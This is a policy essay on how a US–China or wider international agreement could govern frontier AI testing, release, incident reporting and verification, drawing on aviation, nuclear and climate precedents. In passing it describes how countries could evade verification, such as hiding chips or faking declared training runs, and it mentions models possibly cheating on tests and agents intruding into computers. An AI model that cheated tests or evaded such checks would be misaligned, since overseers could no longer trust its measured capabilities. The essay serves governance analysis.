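Washington's most frequent objection is that rules constrain the countries that follow them but not rivals that ignore them. In case A, this is correct unless the agreement includes penalties. In case B, a country may need only good information about its rival, which talks can help provide. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would also learn about the United States, which may be why Trump wants to limit what he shares.

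Information from talks is also easier to fake than information from inspections. A government could describe its testing rules truthfully but not mention a model that its army or a favoured company was secretly using. Common rules on public releases would still have some value, because an open-weight model is hard to hide, but rules on internal use would be much easier to break unnoticed.

Poorer countries might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. A strict release rule could keep a cheap open model from a clinic that can't afford the alternatives, and the officials who wrote the rule might never hear about it. One remedy is to negotiate in a larger body. China has asked for more countries to take part, and every UN member can vote in the General Assembly. The G20 is a compromise, since its members include several developing countries and the African Union, which represents many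 more.

More members would make an agreement fairer but probably slower and vaguer, and most of them could not stop the release of a frontier model. The United States and China, whose companies make most of these models, could agree on release rules between themselves and let other countries help decide what the tests cover and who sees the results. Kenya and India would have no vote on releases, but they would have some say in whether the tests check for safeguards that fail in Kiswahili or Telugu, the kind of gap that the institutes found in their own joint tests.

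## What an agreement on testing and deployment would have to contain

If the United States and China agreed on rules for releasing models, they would have to write them more precisely than their November 2026 understanding on military AI. Scott Bessent said that it covered "any military decisions", but also that "no major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second wording would let a machine order a small strike. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so other governments can't check which wording Trump and Xi accepted.

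An agreement on testing and release would need at least ten parts, and in 2026 none of them is complete.

| Part | What exists in 2026 | What is missing | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Limits on training calculations in EU and South Korean law | A common definition | A dangerous model needs less training than the limit |
| Capability thresholds | Developers' own thresholds | A shared score that triggers a duty | Models outgrow the test |
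| Test method | Guidance for automated tests | Methods for agents, jailbreaks and trials with volunteers | Different settings give different scores |
| Mutual recognition | Arrangements for ordinary laboratories | One for tests of frontier models | Members accept weak tests, or retest to keep rivals out |
| Foreign testers | Voluntary access for a few institutes | A right that the developer's government must respect | That government tells the developer to wait |
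| Incidents | An EU duty on developers; a planned US–China channel | A definition and a deadline | The developer doesn't notice the incident |
| Open weights | EU duties for the most capable open models | A common test before publication | One outsider publishes an equal model |
| Verification | Inspections, satellite images, intelligence | Secure devices that monitor chips | A country hides chips or lies about their use |
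| Breach | EU fines on companies | Penalties for governments | Nobody wants to punish a large member |
| Outsiders | National controls on chip exports | A common trade rule | The outsider is too important to exclude |

### Which models the rules apply to

Governments don't yet agree on how to define the models they want to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions had defined them, 15 by a written description or by the kind of content the model produces. Only the EU and South Korea used a measurable property of the model itself. The 20 jurisdictions covered much the same subjects in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else.

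The EU and South Korea both measure the number of calculations used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and South Korea's limit is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would face the stricter duties in the EU but not in South Korea. This number is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose better methods cut the calculations needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. Matching a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2026 would then take only about 10²⁴ in 2028, far below either limit.

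An agreement could therefore use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. For each capability threshold, the agreement would have to specify a test, a score and a duty. For instance, a developer might have to restrict a model to approved customers if it takes over a particular simulated network in more than 20% of runs. The EU's code of practice currently lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

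Any test written into a treaty would soon be out of date. One model solved AISI's hardest cyber range at the first attempt. Under the aviation treaty of 1944, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can change technical standards by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. A country that opts out of a change must tell the others how its own rules differ. A technical committee could replace AI tests in the same way, although a government might opt out of every new test it disliked.

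### A model tested in one country and sold in two others

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test as if it had run the test itself. Governments already do this for many ordinary products. National accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, and bodies that belong to the international arrangements of two associations, ILAC and IAF, recognise one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, treats membership of such an arrangement as one indicator of a country's capacity for cooperation on AI. But an accredited laboratory usually measures a product against a written standard, and no agreed standard exists for most of a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

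Suppose that a company in country A builds a model and wants to sell hosted access in B and C, and that all three countries have agreed to the 20% threshold. A's institute runs the model 20 times on the simulated network. It succeeds twice, or 10% of the time, so A allows a general release. Before accepting this result, B needs to know:

- exactly which version A tested, and whether the company has changed it since;
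- whether the safeguards were off;
- what tools, instructions and token limit the model had;
- how A counted a success, with records of the runs;
- who did the testing, and who paid for it;
- which risks and languages A left out.

To check A's work, B may also need dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. Canada's institute advises evaluators to withhold such information, so the agreement would need rules for keeping it secret when it is shared. Without those rules, B would have to trust A or repeat the test.

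B decides to run its own test, and the model succeeds 7 times out of 20, or 35%. The difference between the two tests may only be luck. If nine successes fell at random among the 40 runs, a split at least as uneven as two and seven would happen about one time in eight. Together the tests give a rate of 22.5%, just over the threshold, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 38%. Another 200 runs would reduce the margin of error to about six points and would cost only about $34,000, at $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range.

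If the gap remains, the testers should compare their records and rerun the test with each other's set-up. They might find that B had allowed the model twice as many tokens. B's result would still be valid, because an attacker could allow more tokens too. Since each test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, the agreement should count the higher result, once other testers have confirmed that the model didn't cheat. The agreement would also need to limit spending per run, or any government could push a competitor's model over the threshold by paying for enough computing.

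B's result might also differ from A's because B tested something else. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests should match where and why people will use a system. If the safeguards hold in A's language but fail in B's, both results are correct. B could then require a fix before the model goes on sale there, without asking A to withdraw it.

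The agreement would need to name who settles real disagreements and set a deadline. For example, testers from a fourth country could examine the records within two weeks while B kept the model off general sale. C, which may have no testers of its own, should hear about B's result immediately because it relied on A's.

Suppose the reviewers side with B. If the agreement covers only market access, B and C can restrict the model while A leaves it on general sale, and a criminal in A can use it to attack a hospital in B. To prevent this, A would have to promise in advance to restrict its own company's model on the basis of a foreign test. That promise would be much harder to negotiate than recognition of test results. If A broke it, the others could start with the mild penalty of no longer accepting A's tests, and A's developers would then need a separate test in every market.

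Recognition can collapse quickly, as it did in aviation. Other countries had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After its second fatal crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator later insisted on its own review before letting it fly again. Relying on the American certification hadn't protected the passengers, but foreign regulators could step in because they had kept the power and expertise to act for themselves. B would need to keep both too, even if it normally accepted A's tests.

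### Access for foreign testers and rules for open weights

B can't test a closed model before release unless the company provides it, and A's government may object. An agreement could let A's agencies test a new model first, but only for a limited time, such as two weeks, after which approved foreign institutes would get it too. Under that rule, the dispute over British access in September 2026 would have been about whether the deadline had passed. But without an outside remedy, A could still ignore the deadline whenever it thought national security required it.

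The company doesn't want B's testers to copy its weights, and B may not want the company to see secret questions about weapons. One solution is a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and sealed. The model would answer the questions inside the cluster, and only the scores would leave it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such clusters among the things that governments or companies still have to build.

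Testing of an open-weight model has to finish before the company publishes the weights. In the example, B could keep a hosted model off sale during the dispute, but once a company in A has published the weights, people in B can download them. Testers also have to examine the model with its refusals removed and after further training, since anyone who downloads it can make both changes. The agreement would need a notice period long enough for these tests. Testers had at most 11 days with Kimi K3.

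A rule on open weights also has to account for what people can already download, because holding back a model that adds nothing to existing open ones protects nobody. A fair threshold would be based on how much the new model adds, but then the limit would rise whenever a developer outside the agreement published a better one.

### Telling other governments about an incident

The United States and China did not define "incident" when they agreed to set up their incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports what several American analysts thought might count. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts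 down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold produces many unimportant reports, while a high one may exclude the early incidents that governments could learn from.

Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The EU already requires this, but the American task force was still considering it in October. Without such a duty, Washington can report only what a company chooses to tell it. The agreement would also have to set deadlines for each step. If a company had three days to tell its government, and the government one day to tell the others, a foreign victim would hear within four days of the discovery. Because the deadlines start only when an incident is discovered, the agreement would also have to include a duty to monitor agents.

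The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders and harm them. Governments have an extra reason to be honest about such accidents, because foreign instruments can detect the radiation. Workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. But an AI that breaks into a computer system may leave no trace that the victim notices, or a trace that looks like the work of an ordinary criminal.

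A government may also hesitate to report an incident if doing so looks like an admission of guilt or shows where its defences are weak. The agreement could state that a notification does not establish liability, and limit who may read it. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wanted both leaders to be told quickly of an incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

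### What inspectors can and can't verify

Large data centres are fairly easy to find from satellite images and electricity use. Published weights are even easier to check, because anyone can download the file, test it, and compute a digital fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. Chip makers know who bought their chips.

Sales records don't show where a chip is now or who is using it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government was investigating possible chip smuggling in November 2026. That month the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A chip in one of those data centres could be where the seller sent it while someone in another country was using it.

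Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, studied how rival governments could check compliance with rules on AI. Their working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the training a country declares took place as described, and that the country did no undeclared training in known or hidden data centres.

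Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods of detecting cheating. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips that record what they do, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a country could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it works only if someone who knows about the cheating is willing to report it.

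Inspectors could check declared training by repeating small parts of it. Suppose a developer hands over its data, code and saved copies of the model, and inspectors pick 300 segments at random and run them again. If 1% of the segments are false, the inspectors have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%. Baker and colleagues also want tests that would detect data and code designed to fool this kind of check.

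Power meters could show whether declared work accounts for all of a data centre's computing. But in a large data centre, a small error can hide a lot of computing. If inspectors can't account for 5% of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, those 5,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 58 days.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about what governments could do with existing technology. They acknowledge that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The problem then becomes mostly political rather than technical, because inspectors who can walk through a data centre and question its engineers will also learn things that a company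 or an army wants to keep secret.

No inspection can reliably establish what a training run is for. A model trained on protein data to design vaccines may also help design toxins, and the chips, code and data could be the same in both cases. Tests also can't establish an upper limit on what the finished model can do. Baker and colleagues note that even a perfectly verified test score doesn't show whether the rule requiring it makes anyone safer.

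Negotiators can partly avoid these problems by requiring specific actions rather than a promise that a model is safe, which inspectors can't check. Inspectors can check whether a developer ran an agreed test on a particular version of the model and waited for the result. They would also have to confirm that customers were using the version the institute had tested. Comparing answers from the tested and deployed versions is difficult because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different chips.

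Somebody also has to fund this research before governments need it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI set the priorities with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research.

### Certifying countries, as in aviation

An agreement also needs an institution to run it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would check whether a country's laws met international standards and whether the country enforced them. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods contained AI or their suppliers had used it, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a country that continued such trade would risk losing its own certification.

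Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that just a few major players could start the regime, and others would then join to keep their access to trade. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which they think needs a different approach.

Civil aviation already works in a similar way. ICAO audits how well each country supervises aviation safety on eight "critical elements", according to its *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments and adds a penalty. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains that its inspectors assess a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. If the authority fails, airlines from that country can't start new services to the United States. Existing services stay at their current level while the two sides discuss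 the problems, and the FAA can later recommend that the US government suspend or revoke the airlines' permission to fly there, according to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*.

At the beginning of 2011, 22 of the 102 countries that the FAA had assessed fell short of ICAO's standards, Flight Safety Foundation reports. Governments had agreed on those standards decades earlier. An FAA official said that inspectors gave each country the questions and answers in advance, and that the country only had to prove it had applied the standards over a long period. Sharing the answers works for auditing a regulator, but it would ruin many tests of an AI model because the developer could train the model on those answers.

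The main difference from aviation is that an aircraft has to land, so a country can turn away an unsafe airline at the airport. It can't easily recognise a car whose engineers used an uncertified model to write part of its software. The American ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies faces the same difficulty, even though it covers only one company's models. Members would probably enforce the import rule against chatbots and large suppliers but miss most other uses of uncertified models.

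Size is another problem, because few countries could do without American and Chinese AI as easily as the United States can do without a small country's flights. If Britain, Japan and the EU started the organisation without either country, they would have to give up most frontier models or certify countries that hadn't earned it. The design could put strong pressure on a small country that wanted to host careless developers, but it needs at least one of the two largest producers from the start, and preferably both.

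### An inspectorate, as for nuclear material

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a more intrusive option, in which an international body would look for and inspect large data centres, partly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras, and check that none has gone missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

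Chips are the best equivalent of uranium for AI, because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the non-proliferation treaty. It also warns that a national regulator and international inspectors need very different things from hardware. A regulator can usually rely on its own police and courts, while international inspectors have to consider that the government may be helping the company to cheat.

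The comparison with uranium no longer holds once the chips have been used to train a model. A developer can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it does when uranium leaves a site. Someone who examines a training run closely may also learn the techniques that made it succeed, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh material without learning how to build a better reactor.

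The IAEA has also never had to enforce limits on the most powerful countries, which would be the hardest part of an AI inspectorate's job. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and the agency doesn't inspect their arsenals. It can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council, where those five countries have a veto. An AI inspectorate with the same structure could put pressure on a small country but could not punish the United States or China. For these two countries, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. Each side inspected the other's missile sites from 1988, and the treaties depended on each side's ability to leave if the other cheated.

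### A scientific panel, as for the climate

A scientific panel would give governments a common account of the evidence without telling them what to do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, summarises published research, and its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for them to dismiss the findings later, but a full set of reports takes five to seven years.

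*International Institutions for Advanced AI* adds that an AI panel whose members were nominated by governments would be more open to political pressure, because it couldn't draw on a discipline as robust as climate science. Evidence would also be harder to get. Climate researchers can publish measurements of the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to its developer. A panel could still settle some arguments that hold up negotiations, such as how far open models lag behind, but it couldn't decide whether a particular model may go on sale next week.

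### A treaty that waits for others to join

Governments that fear being the only ones to slow down can make their promises conditional on others joining. A treaty might, for example, take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it, so that neither has to follow strict rules while the other does not.

A clause that requires particular countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect can also stop it from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named countries. Several of them have not ratified it, so it is still not in force. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed ratification by any 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. But it also required less of them, since each country sets its own target for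 emissions.

An AI treaty could use a similar formula, taking effect once countries that host 80% of the world's AI computing have joined. A country with more than 20% of it could still block the treaty by staying out. AI chips are also harder to count than emissions, and governments would argue about how to count chips that one country's companies rent in another. The treaty would need terms for withdrawal as well, because a condition that applies only at the start doesn't protect a country whose rival leaves two years later.

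Trump may not sign such an agreement, because he has dismissed global regulation. However, Mint cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Before their September summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

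### What the existing international instruments require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU and 11 other non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, and must have rules on transparency and oversight. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that the measures countries take should depend on how serious and how likely the harm is.

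The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua explains. Each country must also address the risks from other companies, but may choose how. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. It doesn't oblige anyone to test a frontier model before release, accept a foreign test or report an incident to another government. The treaty may help a citizen whose benefits office uses a biased program more than a government worried about cyberattacks.

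The United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed the treaty, but a country has to ratify it before the duties apply. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession in spring 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and left the final decision to the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote.

The United Nations includes almost every country but requires less of them. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution created the UN's scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but can't recommend any, and its work excludes military AI. In the Dialogue, governments can compare experience and hear from companies and researchers. The resolution doesn't require governments to attend, test models or tell each other about incidents.
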